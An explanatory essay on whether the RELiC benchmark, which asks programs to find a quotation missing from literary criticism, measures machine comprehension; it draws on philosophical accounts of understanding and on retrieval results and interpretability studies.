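# Do tests of deep textual interpretation measure machine comprehension?

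## The missing-quotation test and the argument built on it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Researchers often measure how well these programs read by asking them questions about a text, but a program can sometimes find the answer just by matching words in the question to words in the text. Some tests aim to prevent this, so that the program has to interpret the text. In one of them, the program is given a page of literary criticism from which a quotation from a novel has been removed, and it has to find the quotation in the novel. Whether success on such a test shows that a machine comprehends what it reads depends on what the task demands and on what comprehension means.

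### An example from Austen

*RELiC* (Thai, Chang and colleagues, 2022) introduces the task with a scene from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* in which the heroine, Elizabeth Bennet, turns down an invitation to join a walk. The critic David Monaghan, writing in 1980, says that the wording of her refusal serves to "group Darcy with the snobbish Bingley sisters", and he quotes her words as evidence. Darcy is the proud, rich man she later marries. The task removes the quotation from Monaghan's commentary and gives the program the remaining commentary and all 7,514 sentences of the novel. The program must find the words he quoted.

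In the novel, Darcy and Miss Bingley are walking in the shrubbery when they meet Elizabeth with Mrs. Hurst, Miss Bingley's sister. Mrs. Hurst takes Darcy's free arm. The path has room for only three, so Elizabeth has to walk alone. Darcy feels that this is rude and proposes a wider path. Elizabeth laughs and tells them to stay where they are: "You are charmingly grouped, and appear to uncommon advantage." She adds that a fourth person would spoil the picturesque.

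Elizabeth's reply contains no names and doesn't mention sisters, snobbery or walking. The critic's sentence names Darcy and the Bingleys, but they appear throughout the book, so their names do little to narrow the search. The one remaining verbal clue is that the critic writes "group" and Elizabeth says "grouped". This would help a program somewhat, but only if it strips word endings rather than treating the two as different words.

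The topic is not a much better guide. In the next chapter, Miss Bingley and Elizabeth walk up and down the drawing room and invite Darcy to join them. He declines, and suggests they may be walking because they know their figures "appear to the greatest advantage" that way. Within a few lines, the passage has a walk, an invitation, a refusal, Darcy and a Bingley sister, and it even echoes Elizabeth's phrase. By subject, it fits Monaghan's sentence better than the right answer does. But the wrong person refuses, and the refusal doesn't put Darcy in anyone's company. To choose the shrubbery passage, a reader has to notice that "charmingly" is not a compliment. Elizabeth pretends to admire three people as if they were scenery, and so groups Darcy with the women who have just snubbed her.

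The line also alludes to William Gilpin, whose illustrated guides to the English landscape had made the semi-technical word "picturesque" fashionable. Litz (1979), in *The Picturesque in Pride and Prejudice*, traces Elizabeth's remark to a passage on "the doctrine of grouping larger cattle", where Gilpin says that three make a good group and four are a difficulty. Elizabeth is in effect calling Darcy and the two ladies cows, as the Gardens Trust's *William Gilpin and the Picturesque in Pride and Prejudice* explains for modern visitors who would miss it. A reader can't work this out from the words alone. But a reader who has never heard of Gilpin, and so understands only about half of the joke, can still fill Monaghan's gap correctly, because his claim needs only the irony.

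### How the test works

RELiC (Retrieving Evidence for Literary Claims) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. It has 78,574 gaps like the one in Monaghan's page. Katherine Thai, Yapei Chang, Kalpesh Krishna and Mohit Iyyer, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Smith College, published it at the main computational linguistics conference, held in Dublin in May 2022.

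They started from 79 public-domain works, nearly all of them novels, from *Sense and Sensibility* (1811) to *1984* (1949). They then searched the HathiTrust Digital Library, a shared repository of volumes from research libraries, for every sentence of ten words or more from those works. If a sentence turned up in another book, there was a fair chance that a critic was quoting it, but the book could also be a different edition of the novel, a writing manual or an advertisement. So they threw out volumes with hundreds of matches, which are usually the novel itself, and volumes with only one or two, which are seldom criticism. They also removed page references, because a program could use them to locate the quotation.

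RELiC retains criticism from 8,836 sources. Each item shows a gap with up to four sentences of the critic's text on either side, because HathiTrust allowed the release of at most eight. The missing quotation can be up to five sentences long, and the candidates are all the passages of the same length in the same book, about 32,000 for *War and Peace*. None of the books in the final test are used for training, so a program cannot score by recalling a quotation from RELiC's own training items.

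The items vary in what they require. Thai and colleagues examined 200 of them by hand. In 151, the critic used the quotation as evidence for a claim about the work, as Monaghan does. In 31, the critic was only retelling the plot and used the quotation as part of the summary. The remaining 18 were not literary analysis at all. Critics can use the same sentence for either purpose. In *O Pioneers!*, Willa Cather writes that a human face was set toward the land "with love and yearning". One critic quotes this to prepare a claim that the heroine becomes the land's goddess, and another quotes it while summarising the story. Finding the missing quotation in the second critic's passage is much closer to ordinary plot-following.

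The programs first tried on RELiC were retrievers, which rank candidate passages by how well they match a query. Here the query is a piece of criticism with its quotation removed. An older kind of retriever counts shared words. A newer kind represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained so that texts treated as alike have embeddings that lie close together. The retriever that Thai and colleagues built turns each piece of criticism and each candidate passage into a list of 768 numbers. It scores a pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, then ranks the candidates from highest score to lowest. Success is usually measured by recall@k, the share of questions for which the right passage is among the top *k* candidates.

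Which sentences count as "alike" in such a system depends on its training. A program trained on paraphrases will put two sentences close together when they mean the same thing. Thai and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of criticism and quotation, and a program trained that way could in principle learn to put Monaghan's sentence next to Elizabeth's, though the two share almost no words. It would still be comparing lists of numbers. It is harder to say whether it would also be interpreting, and calling the comparison "similarity" makes that difficulty easy to miss.

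A human reader would work this out by close reading, the detailed analysis of how a passage's wording and form produce its meaning. One small part of that is noticing that Elizabeth applies "charmingly" and "picturesque", which are words for a view, to her hosts.

Teachers test this skill with essays, which are slow to mark and open to dispute. A hidden quotation is hard to find, but the answer is easy to check. The critic chose the quotation years ago and published it, so nobody has to write a question or judge a reading. A marker just compares the program's answer with the quotation the critic used. In a follow-up paper, *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025), Thai and Iyyer, two of the original four authors, say the task needs the same understanding of plot and subtext as literary analysis does, "with the advantage of being easily verifiable". They also grant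 that scholars don't work this way. A scholar usually adjusts the claim and the quotations to fit each other, whereas the program receives a finished claim and looks for one missing quotation.

### The argument, step by step

Set out in full, the case for treating a RELiC score as a measure of comprehension looks like this:

1. A critic's claim and the passage the critic quotes for it have little surface similarity, meaning likeness in words or general topic that one can measure without working out how one text bears on the other.
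2. So a program that matches texts by surface similarity will fail to find the passage.
3. What remains is to recognise literary devices, such as irony, and to apply general theories of interpretation.
4. Doing that is comprehension.
5. So a high score shows comprehension, and a low score shows its absence.

Thai and colleagues assert the first three steps. They contrast RELiC with retrieval tasks such as fact-checking, where question and answer tend to resemble each other, and they write that a program has to grasp complex literary devices and "apply general theories of interpretation", without saying which theories. They also come close to the fourth step, writing in their abstract that solving the task "requires a deep understanding of complex literary and linguistic phenomena". Understanding irony as a phenomenon is perhaps narrower than comprehending a novel, though a hurried reader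 will miss the difference.

It is mostly such readers who take the last two steps. Hakari-Bench's *NanoBIRCO / NanoBIRCORelic* page, which describes a small later version of the task, lists "literary interpretation" as one of the things it is useful for evaluating. Thai and Iyyer themselves open their follow-up by asking how well models "understand literary fiction", and use this one task to address the question. The habit is widespread in the field. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an Oxford thesis, notes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the model's capabilities. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2023) collects benchmark makers' descriptions of what their tests measure, and "understanding" comes up repeatedly, even for tests that only require deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

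Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, gives the general form of this reasoning, which he thinks researchers typically leave implicit. To be good at a task *T*, an agent needs a set of capabilities *C<sub>T</sub>*. If competent language users also rely on those capabilities when they use language, so that *C<sub>T</sub>* is a subset of all their capabilities, *C<sub>L</sub>*, then a system that does well on *T* is a step towards a model of language competence. For RELiC, *T* is finding the missing quotation, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is supposed to include the ability to detect irony and to understand how evidence supports a reading.

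The conclusion makes two claims, that success shows interpretation and that failure shows its absence, and they need different support. The first holds if the task cannot be done without interpretation. The second would also require that the ability to interpret be enough on its own to produce the right answer, and it plainly isn't. A program might read irony well and still fail because it is given each candidate sentence without the surrounding scene and cannot tell who "you" refers to. It might also pick a different passage that supports the critic's claim just as well. People who cite low scores as proof that machines don't understand literature are relying on the second, weaker claim.

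The claim about success also has a gap. It is an argument by elimination, so the failure of matching shows a need for interpretation only if there is no third way to find the passage. There may be several. Critics in RELiC quote, on average, about 16 percent of the sentences in a work. A program that could predict which sentences critics tend to quote, without looking at the critic's claim, could discard about five out of six candidates. That wouldn't find the answer by itself, but it would raise the score without interpreting the text.

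### Two questions in one

So the argument runs together two questions. One is whether the task demands interpretation. The other is whether passing it proves understanding.

The first is about the task, and researchers can investigate it by experiment. Schlangen describes the standard method, which is to withhold information that should be crucial and see whether a program still does well. For RELiC, that could mean hiding the critic's claim and leaving only the candidate passages. He adds in a footnote that even if a machine can do a task without a capability, people may still need that capability, because they could not pick up the statistical correlations that the machine exploits. A test can therefore require students to interpret a text even if a program can pass without doing so.

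The issue here is construct validity, psychologists' term for the degree to which a test score reflects the capacity the test is said to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that language-model researchers know only the statistical conditions well: the items should be a representative sample, they should be independent of the test-takers, and there should be enough of them. RELiC, with over 78,000 items, easily meets the last condition. But a benchmark could meet all three and still be solvable by a trick. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on tasks in invented languages and found that systems with strong scores elsewhere struggled. It concludes that many benchmarks never clearly establish that success requires the capability they are named for.

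Even if RELiC passed that examination, and no program could do well on RELiC without working out how a passage bears on a claim, the second question would still be open. Someone could still hold that a score records only what a system did on certain items. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) takes this view of its own scores, which it says reflect "observed *performance* rather than underlying *competence*", although its title uses the word "understanding". Someone else could reply that competence is just reliable performance across enough cases, and that no teacher has ever checked a pupil for anything more.

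More items would not settle that disagreement, since the two sides differ over what they are counting. *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) complains that designers of reading tests usually start by looking for questions that seem difficult, and rarely by considering what a system should comprehend. RELiC is open to the same complaint. The RELiC paper gives good reasons for thinking the task difficult and says a solver must understand irony and metaphor, among other things, but it does not say what a machine would have to do, beyond finding the passage, to count as having understood it.

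## What it could mean for a machine to understand a text

A program might find the missing quotation every time, for any critic and any novel, including novels that appeared after its training ended. But it outputs only the quotation and cannot explain why it picked, for example, Elizabeth's remark that her hosts are "charmingly grouped". Two people could agree about everything this program does and still disagree about whether it understands what it reads, because they use "understand" differently.

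In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) sort out the main uses of the word "understand". The group, which includes a philosopher, a psychologist and a computer scientist, doesn't defend any one account. They want people who claim that a machine understands something to say what they mean and what would count as evidence.

### Performance as proof and performance as a clue

Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and ask anyone who makes a claim about it to name both. The system might be language models in general, one trained model, one trained model with web search, or a model and a person working together, who could understand something that neither understands alone. The target also needs to be specific, because a program could understand English grammar but miss irony, or catch the irony of one remark but have no grasp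 of *Pride and Prejudice* as a whole. By this standard, "language models understand literature" is still too vague to check.

Two imaginary programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured distances and returns the entry for that time. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so on one test EQUATION gets only 76 percent of the answers right, while LOOK-UP gets 83 percent. One scientist concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better because it scored higher. Another prefers EQUATION because it contains something about how the distances come about. The first scientist thinks understanding consists of performance, while the second thinks performance is only evidence of understanding. Anyone who reads a RELiC score as a measure of understanding has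 to take one of these views, and people rarely say which.

### Understanding as ability

On an ability account, a system understands a text if it can do what people who understand the text can do. For Elizabeth's reply, that would include explaining why "charmingly" is not a compliment, inferring that she now counts Darcy among the people who snubbed her, applying the same reading the next time she is suspiciously polite, and correcting someone who thinks she is being gracious. The philosopher James Woodward puts most weight on questions about what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether the same words would still be mockery if Mrs. Hurst had made room for Elizabeth on the path.

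The view has a long history. Wittgenstein equated a word's meaning with its use, and some philosophers have extended this to understanding, so that understanding "bottle" means being able to use the word properly in different situations. Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages, also relies on behaviour alone, though Turing was asking about thought rather than understanding.

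An ability account doesn't have to favour LOOK-UP. Suppose LOOK-UP's table has entries only for whole seconds, and someone asks both programs about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION answers about 31 metres, and LOOK-UP has no answer. This is why ability theorists care so much about performance on new cases, and why many benchmark designers now include cases unlike anything in the training data.

It is hard to tell which ability a set of right answers reveals. A program that does well on RELiC might be good at judging evidence, or good at judging evidence about novels, or merely familiar with what academic critics like to quote. The question seldom comes up with human candidates. As Chen and colleagues point out, a high score on the American bar exam is good evidence of legal understanding in a law student, because in people the score tends to go along with other knowledge and experience. Nobody can assume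 that a machine with a high score also has that other knowledge and experience.

### Understanding as a model inside the system

On model-based accounts, a system understands a story if it has an internal representation whose structure matches the story's: who is where, what each person wants, and what led to what. Artificial intelligence researchers often call this representation a world model. The best evidence for it comes from examining the system's internal workings, and test scores are at most indirect evidence.

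The two accounts can disagree sharply about the same system. Researchers trained a system on taxi routes, and it became good at predicting them. But when they reconstructed the street map its predictions implied, they found streets that could not exist. An ability theorist might say that the system understood how to get around the city, at least when no roads were closed, while a model theorist would say that it never understood the city's layout.

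Model-based accounts have two weak points. First, someone has to specify the right internal structure, and for most targets nobody has. Second, a structure could be present without affecting behaviour. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. Few people would say that this person understands the law. Model theorists therefore usually want the representation to guide behaviour as well, which makes understanding depend partly on abilities.

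### History and experience

Some philosophers add a further requirement to either account, such as having the right history. When an image classifier puts a picture in "class 949", this is a judgement about strawberries because the people who labelled its training images were looking at strawberries. Similarly, an AI therapist might come to know a patient called Alex through months of conversation. There might be another Alex, whom it has never met, so similar that talking to her would have left the program in exactly the same state. If it seems right to say that the program understands only the first Alex, then understanding depends partly on the past, and examining the program's present state could not reveal which Alex it understands.

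The other candidate is experience. When a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the girl hasn't felt it, not that she can't define the word. Some people think that understanding another person's grief requires feeling some of it. Chen and colleagues are cautious about this view because there is no accepted way to measure experience, and because even if people need to have felt love to form a good model of it, the understanding might lie in the model rather than the feeling.

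### Searle's room

The best-known argument that right answers are not enough to show understanding began with programs that Roger Schank's group built at Yale in the 1970s. These programs could answer questions about things a story left unsaid. In one example, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. Some researchers said that a program had understood this story if it answered that the man did not eat the hamburger.

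Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself doing the program's job. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, going only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the symbols make up a story and some questions about it, and what he hands back are answers as good as a native speaker's. The argument then runs:

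1. If running the right program were enough to understand Chinese stories, anyone who ran it would understand them.
2. Searle, in the room, runs the program.
3. He doesn't understand a word of the stories.
4. So running the program is not enough, and neither is giving the right answers.

Defenders of the systems reply reject the first premise. They say that the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But a defender can say that the man now hosts a second system, and that he has no more access to its understanding than to most of what goes on in his brain.

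This reply shows that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the room understands, though it doesn't prove that the room does. Searle's argument then rests on a feeling that rules and paper could never add up to understanding. He holds that understanding needs something with the causal powers of a brain, but people who don't already share the feeling have little reason to accept that.

The robot reply is another of the six replies listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. In this version, the room gets cameras and limbs so that its symbols connect to things in the world. Searle says that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols.

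### Block's table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argues against the idea that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. People could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. He imagines a huge team of programmers listing every one in which one party's side makes sense, and a machine that stores the list. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the questioner replies, it searches again for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

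If being able to respond sensibly were enough for intelligence, this machine would be intelligent. Block thinks it plainly has "the intelligence of a toaster". A programmer thought of and wrote down every joke it makes. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that he plays brilliantly using only their skill.

Defenders of the behavioural view have two good answers. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replying directly to Block, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. Block's machine also has a limit that people lack, since its programmers must fix the length of the conversation in advance, and an ability theorist could require a capacity without such a limit.

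The other answer is that the table would be too large to build in practice. If the questioner has just 10,000 possible sentences to choose from at each of 20 turns, the table must cover 10,000<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>80</sup>, conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, so his conclusion that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence still holds. But no real program that converses well about new things can be using such a table, so its conversation remains good evidence that it works in some better way.

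That defence is much weaker for a fixed benchmark. A Block machine for conversation will never exist, but anyone could build one for RELiC, since a table with the missing quotation for every item would fit on a phone. A language model trained on the critics' books might already work partly like such a table, by recalling quotations it memorised.

### The octopus

Searle and Block both grant their machines perfect answers. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, think that a program trained only on text would sooner or later give wrong ones. They define meaning as a relation *M* between expressions and communicative intents, the things that speakers use expressions to get across. It is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), and to understand an expression *e* is to recover the intent *i* behind it. Their argument goes as follows:

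1. Communicative intents are about something outside language, whether the physical world or an imagined one.
2. A system that learns only to predict text meets the expressions and never the intents.
3. Nobody can learn how two sets of things are paired by seeing only one of the sets.
4. So such a system cannot learn meaning.

To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by underwater telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island, but it learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", the kind of thing B used to say. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice. The octopus cannot help, because it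 has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Any current chatbot will offer sensible advice. Bender and Koller allowed that a system could score well without understanding on tasks where perfection isn't expected, so the improvement weakens their forecast but doesn't refute their argument outright.

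Philosophers who tie meaning to a word's role in language and thought reject the first premise. On their view, understanding "bachelor" is largely knowing how it connects with "man" and "unmarried", and a text contains many such connections. Block himself defended a theory of this kind in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986). Bender and Koller answer that connections between words leave out the purpose of language, which is to communicate something to someone. Their answer is most convincing for coconuts and less so for Darcy, because no one can point to Darcy outside the novel and readers learn everything they know about him from sentences. Those sentences still use words like "walk" and "laugh", which readers learned from life. The definition also equates understanding a text with recovering what its author meant, and literary critics dispute whether interpretation aims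 at that.

The second premise no longer describes most systems in use. Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings of text. Developers now also train models on images, on the results of running computer code and on people's judgements of their answers. Chen and colleagues count human feedback and labelled pictures as ways the world can causally affect what a model produces. Bender and Koller themselves imagine a model that learns the programming language Java from code alone and so cannot know what a program does when it runs. But they accept that the model might learn some of the meaning if the code came with tests pairing inputs with outputs and the model could recognise them as tests.

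They make the same allowance for reading tests. A dataset that specifies how one piece of text relates to another contains more than form, they write, and a good enough model might learn some aspects of meaning from it. The retriever that Thai and colleagues trained on pairs of criticism and quotation learned from this kind of data. So even if the octopus argument is sound, it doesn't rule out that this retriever learned something about meaning.

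### Evidence from inside the models

One way to tell a thinker from a lookup table that gives the same answers is to look inside. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that evidence about a model's internal workings can support claims of understanding, provided one first says what understanding is. They take it to be grasping connections, and they distinguish three levels. A system has conceptual understanding when it connects the many appearances of one thing. It understands the state of the world when it connects things into facts and keeps track as the facts change. It has principled understanding when it finds the rule that connects many facts.

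Their example of the first level is a pattern of activity that researchers at Anthropic found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern appeared when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or a text that mentioned it, in any of several languages. It reached full strength only for that bridge. To test whether the model used the pattern or merely produced it as a side effect, the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum. When they then asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

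For the second level, Beckmann and Queloz turn to Othello, a board game in which each move can flip several of the opponent's discs. Researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves. It learned to produce legal moves, even after an opening they had left out of its training, so it was not simply replaying stored games. They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and the best probes had an error rate of 1.7 percent. A sceptic can object that being able to read something off a system doesn't mean that the system represents it. Jet streams can be read off a climate simulation, but nobody thinks the simulation understands them. So the researchers changed the model's internal record of a single disc. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one.

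The third example is arithmetic on a loop of 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 makes 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. A small model first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the new ones right. When researchers examined how it worked, they found that it treated each number *a* as an angle, 2π*ka*/113, for five different values of *k*. It combined the angles of the two numbers *a* and *b* with the school formula cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching formula for sines. It then scored every possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is highest when *c* is correct. Other answers can come close for one value of *k*, but only the right one scores highest for all five. The model had changed from something like LOOK-UP to something like EQUATION.

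Beckmann and Queloz don't conclude that models generally work this way. They describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms of very uneven quality, all running at once. To add 36 and 59, one version of Claude combines a rough estimate of about 92 with a separate calculation that the last digit must be 5. Models also have mechanisms for valid logical inference, but cruder ones can override them, so that a model rejects a valid argument because its premises sound silly. They therefore argue that even broad success on tests cannot show whether a model relied on a principle or on many shortcuts. A good RELiC score could come from a grasp of irony mixed with a feel for the sort of sentence critics like to quote.

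This evidence is a better reply to Block than to Searle. The Othello model is clearly not a table of stored games. But Searle could add a page to his rulebook on which he updates a grid of marks after every move, and he still wouldn't know that he was playing a game. Finding the right connections in a model won't convince someone who thinks understanding takes more than having those connections.

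In practice, such evidence would also be hard to collect for literature. The Othello researchers knew what to look for because the rules fix what is on the board after each move. Someone looking for a representation of *Pride and Prejudice* inside a model would first have to say what a reader of the novel ought to have in mind.

### Saying what there is to understand

Dunietz and colleagues wanted the designers of reading tests to do the same, instead of starting from what looks difficult. They compared the usual approach to that of someone who trains as a sprinter by looking around the gym and copying whatever exercises seem hard. Question-writers also skip what is obvious to them. They don't ask whether Elizabeth is outdoors, but a reader who doesn't know that she is cannot follow the scene.

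Their alternative begins with content. For stories, they propose a Template of Understanding, a minimum that any reader should have grasped, based on psychological research into what people keep track of as they read. It has four groups of questions:

- Spatial: where is everyone and everything, and how does that change?
- Temporal: what happens, in what order, and how long does each state of affairs last?
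- Causal: how does one event or state lead to the next?
- Motivational: how do people's beliefs, desires and feelings lead to what they do?

"Why" questions have many acceptable answers, so Dunietz and colleagues treat each one as a comparison. In one of their examples, a dog called Rover runs out into the rain, barks and runs back in. The question is then why he went in rather than staying where he was. A full answer links several facts: it is raining, things outdoors get wet and things indoors don't, going in will put him indoors, and he would rather be dry, as most dogs would.

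They tested the idea on two short stories from a collection of English exams for Chinese schoolchildren. In one, a man gets a lift home by pretending to guide the driver, Mr. Green, to a hotel. They wrote 201 multiple-choice questions in 98 groups, with the questions in each group asking for the same information in different ways. XLNet, one of the strongest models of its day, had scored about 82 percent on the original exam questions. On the new ones it scored 37 percent, compared with 15 for guessing and an average of 96 for two human readers. Many of its right answers depended on how the question was worded. When it had to answer every question in a group correctly to get credit, its score fell to 20 percent, compared with 4 for guessing and 93 for the readers.

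XLNet dates from 2019, so its score of 37 percent doesn't show what models can do now. The experiment was also small, with two stories and two human readers. But asking the same question in several ways is still a good method, because it separates understanding the story from luck with one phrasing. RELiC has no such check, since each gap comes with only one critic's wording of the claim. A program that found Elizabeth's line from Monaghan's sentence might have missed it if he had written "lump together" instead of "group".

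The template would cover much of the shrubbery scene, including the path wide enough for only three people, the snub, and Elizabeth's reasons for staying behind. It is explicitly a minimum for comprehension and leaves out a story's message. RELiC tests for something beyond that minimum without checking that a program meets it. A program could match Monaghan's claim to the right sentence without knowing that Elizabeth is standing on a path.

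### What a test on texts can reach

On an ability account, the program that always finds the quotation but cannot say why has a partial understanding. It can tell which passage supports which claim, even in books it has not seen before, but it cannot correct a critic who has misread the scene. Some human readers are a little like this, in that they recognize tone well but cannot describe it. Tests on texts give direct evidence about this kind of understanding, and a tester can learn more by asking the program for reasons, or by rewording the claim to see whether its answer changes.

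For a model theorist, the program's perfect record on brand-new novels makes it very unlikely that it relies on a stored table, but leaves open what it uses instead. The program's silence doesn't count against it, since a system might represent Elizabeth's mockery without being able to put it into words. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to locate that representation, change it from mockery to sincere praise, and see whether the program then chose a different passage.

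If understanding requires the right history, the relevant evidence is the record of how the program learned, because two programs with different pasts could give identical answers. Bender and Koller expect a system with no link to the world to make a mistake eventually, but a missing-quotation test is poorly suited to exposing this, because the question and the answer are both text and the system never has to connect a word to an object. The score also doesn't help someone who thinks that getting Elizabeth's joke includes finding it funny, or someone whom Searle has convinced, since the man in his room would find every quotation without understanding any of them.

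## Surface similarity, and what is left when it fails

The argument for RELiC begins with the claim that a critic's sentence and the passage it describes have too little in common for a program to match them by similarity. Whether that is true depends on how the program measures similarity.

### Counting shared words

The standard word-counting method is BM25, which dates from the 1990s and still serves as the usual baseline for search. It ignores word order. For a query *Q* and a passage *D*, it adds up a contribution from every word *w* in the query:

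score(*D*, *Q*) = Σ idf(*w*) × *f*(*k*<sub>1</sub> + 1) / (*f* + *k*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *b* + *b* × *d*/*L*))

Here *f* is the number of times *w* occurs in the passage, *d* is the passage's length in words, and *L* is the average length of all the passages. The factor idf(*w*) makes rare words count for more. If *n* of the *N* passages contain the word, a common version is idf(*w*) = ln((*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5)). The settings *k*<sub>1</sub> and *b* control how much repetition and length matter. Thai and colleagues used *k*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 and *b* = 0.9. With those values, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length adds its idf to the score, and a second occurrence adds another 20 percent of its idf. In a passage twice as long as average, a single occurrence adds about 77 percent of its idf.

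Suppose a novel has 5,000 passages of equal length, with "she" in 1,500 of them, "thought" in 200 and "regret" in 20. The three words then have idf values of 0.85, 3.18 and 5.49. If a critic's text contains all three, a passage with "she" and "thought" scores about 4.02, while a passage with only "regret" scores 5.49 and ranks higher, regardless of what the critic says about regret.

### Comparing embeddings

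An embedding retriever's score for a pair is the dot product of **c**, the criticism's embedding, and **q**, the passage's:

**c** · **q** = *c*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>*q*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c*<sub>768</sub>*q*<sub>768</sub>

The retriever that Thai and colleagues trained on RELiC, which they call dense-RELiC, uses one neural network for the criticism and another for the passages. Both start as copies of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Training adjusts them to reduce a quantity known as a contrastive loss:

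loss = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ln [ exp(**c**<sub>*i*</sub> · **q**<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(**c**<sub>*i*</sub> · **q**<sub>*j*</sub>) ]

Each training step uses 100 pieces of criticism about one book and the 100 quotations missing from them. The fraction in square brackets is the right quotation's share of the total of the exponentiated scores for all 100. With only three quotations, if the right one scored 2 and the others 1 and 0, its share would be 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or about 67 percent, for a loss of 0.41. Raising the right quotation's score to 4 would increase its share to 94 percent and reduce the loss to 0.07.

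The choice of wrong answers affects what the networks can learn. All 100 quotations come from the same book, so recognising the author's style doesn't help. Critics chose all of them, so favouring quotable sentences doesn't help much either. The networks have to find something that connects a particular piece of criticism with a particular quotation.

But the passage network doesn't receive the criticism as input. It computes the 768 numbers for Elizabeth's "charmingly grouped" from those words alone, so they are the same whether the critic is writing about snobbery or landscape. Dense-RELiC therefore cannot use Monaghan's claim to reinterpret the remark as mockery. Anything a critic might see in the remark must already be encoded in those numbers.

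### The 2022 results

Each test question had 4,888 candidate passages on average, so a random guess would be right about 0.02 percent of the time. Besides BM25 and dense-RELiC, Thai and colleagues tested four neural retrievers without training them on RELiC. Other researchers had trained SIM on 16.8 million paraphrases, DPR and c-REALM to find text that answers questions, and ColBERT to rank web search results. The table gives each retriever's results with the amount of context that produced its best recall@1.

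| Retriever | Recall@1 (%) | Recall@10 (%) | Recall@100 (%) | Average rank of the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2,445 |
| BM25 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 19.7 | 1,387 |
| SIM | 1.3 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 1,350 |
| DPR | 1.3 | 6.6 | 22.2 | 1,205 |
| c-REALM | 1.6 | 7.1 | 21.7 | 1,332 |
| ColBERT | 2.9 | 11.0 | 27.9 | not available |
| dense-RELiC | 9.4 | 32.4 | 60.8 | 377 |

These numbers mostly support the first step of the argument, that criticism and quotation have little surface similarity. The most telling result is from SIM, which was good at recognising sentences that mean the same thing but did no better than counting words, so a critic's claim is usually not a restatement of the passage.

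Still, BM25 did about 60 times better than chance at putting the right passage first. For example, it correctly retrieved the passage from *The Great Gatsby* in which the narrator watches the sky bloom in a window until Mrs. McKee's shrill voice calls him back. The critic then discusses the blooming sky and the voice that "calls him back", repeating half the quotation. Critics tend to repeat a passage's words when they comment closely on its wording. The first step is therefore weakest for close reading, which is the skill RELiC is supposed to test.

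The form of the query may also explain some of the untrained neural retrievers' poor results. A RELiC query averages 158 words, much longer than the questions these programs usually handle. When Thai and colleagues increased the context from one sentence on each side of the gap to four, c-REALM's recall@1 fell from 1.6 to 0.9 percent and ColBERT's from 2.9 to 1.9. The retrievers were also easy to mislead with shared words. In a three-choice version of the task, where the wrong options were BM25's top choices, most of the retrievers did worse than guessing.

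Dense-RELiC, by contrast, benefited from the longer context. Its recall@1 rose from 7.8 percent with one sentence on each side of the gap to 9.4 percent with four. The text before the gap helped more than the text after it. Recall@1 was 6.8 percent with only the four sentences before the gap and 5.2 percent with only the four after it, which was no better than with a single sentence before it. This is probably because critics tend to say what a quotation will show before they give it.

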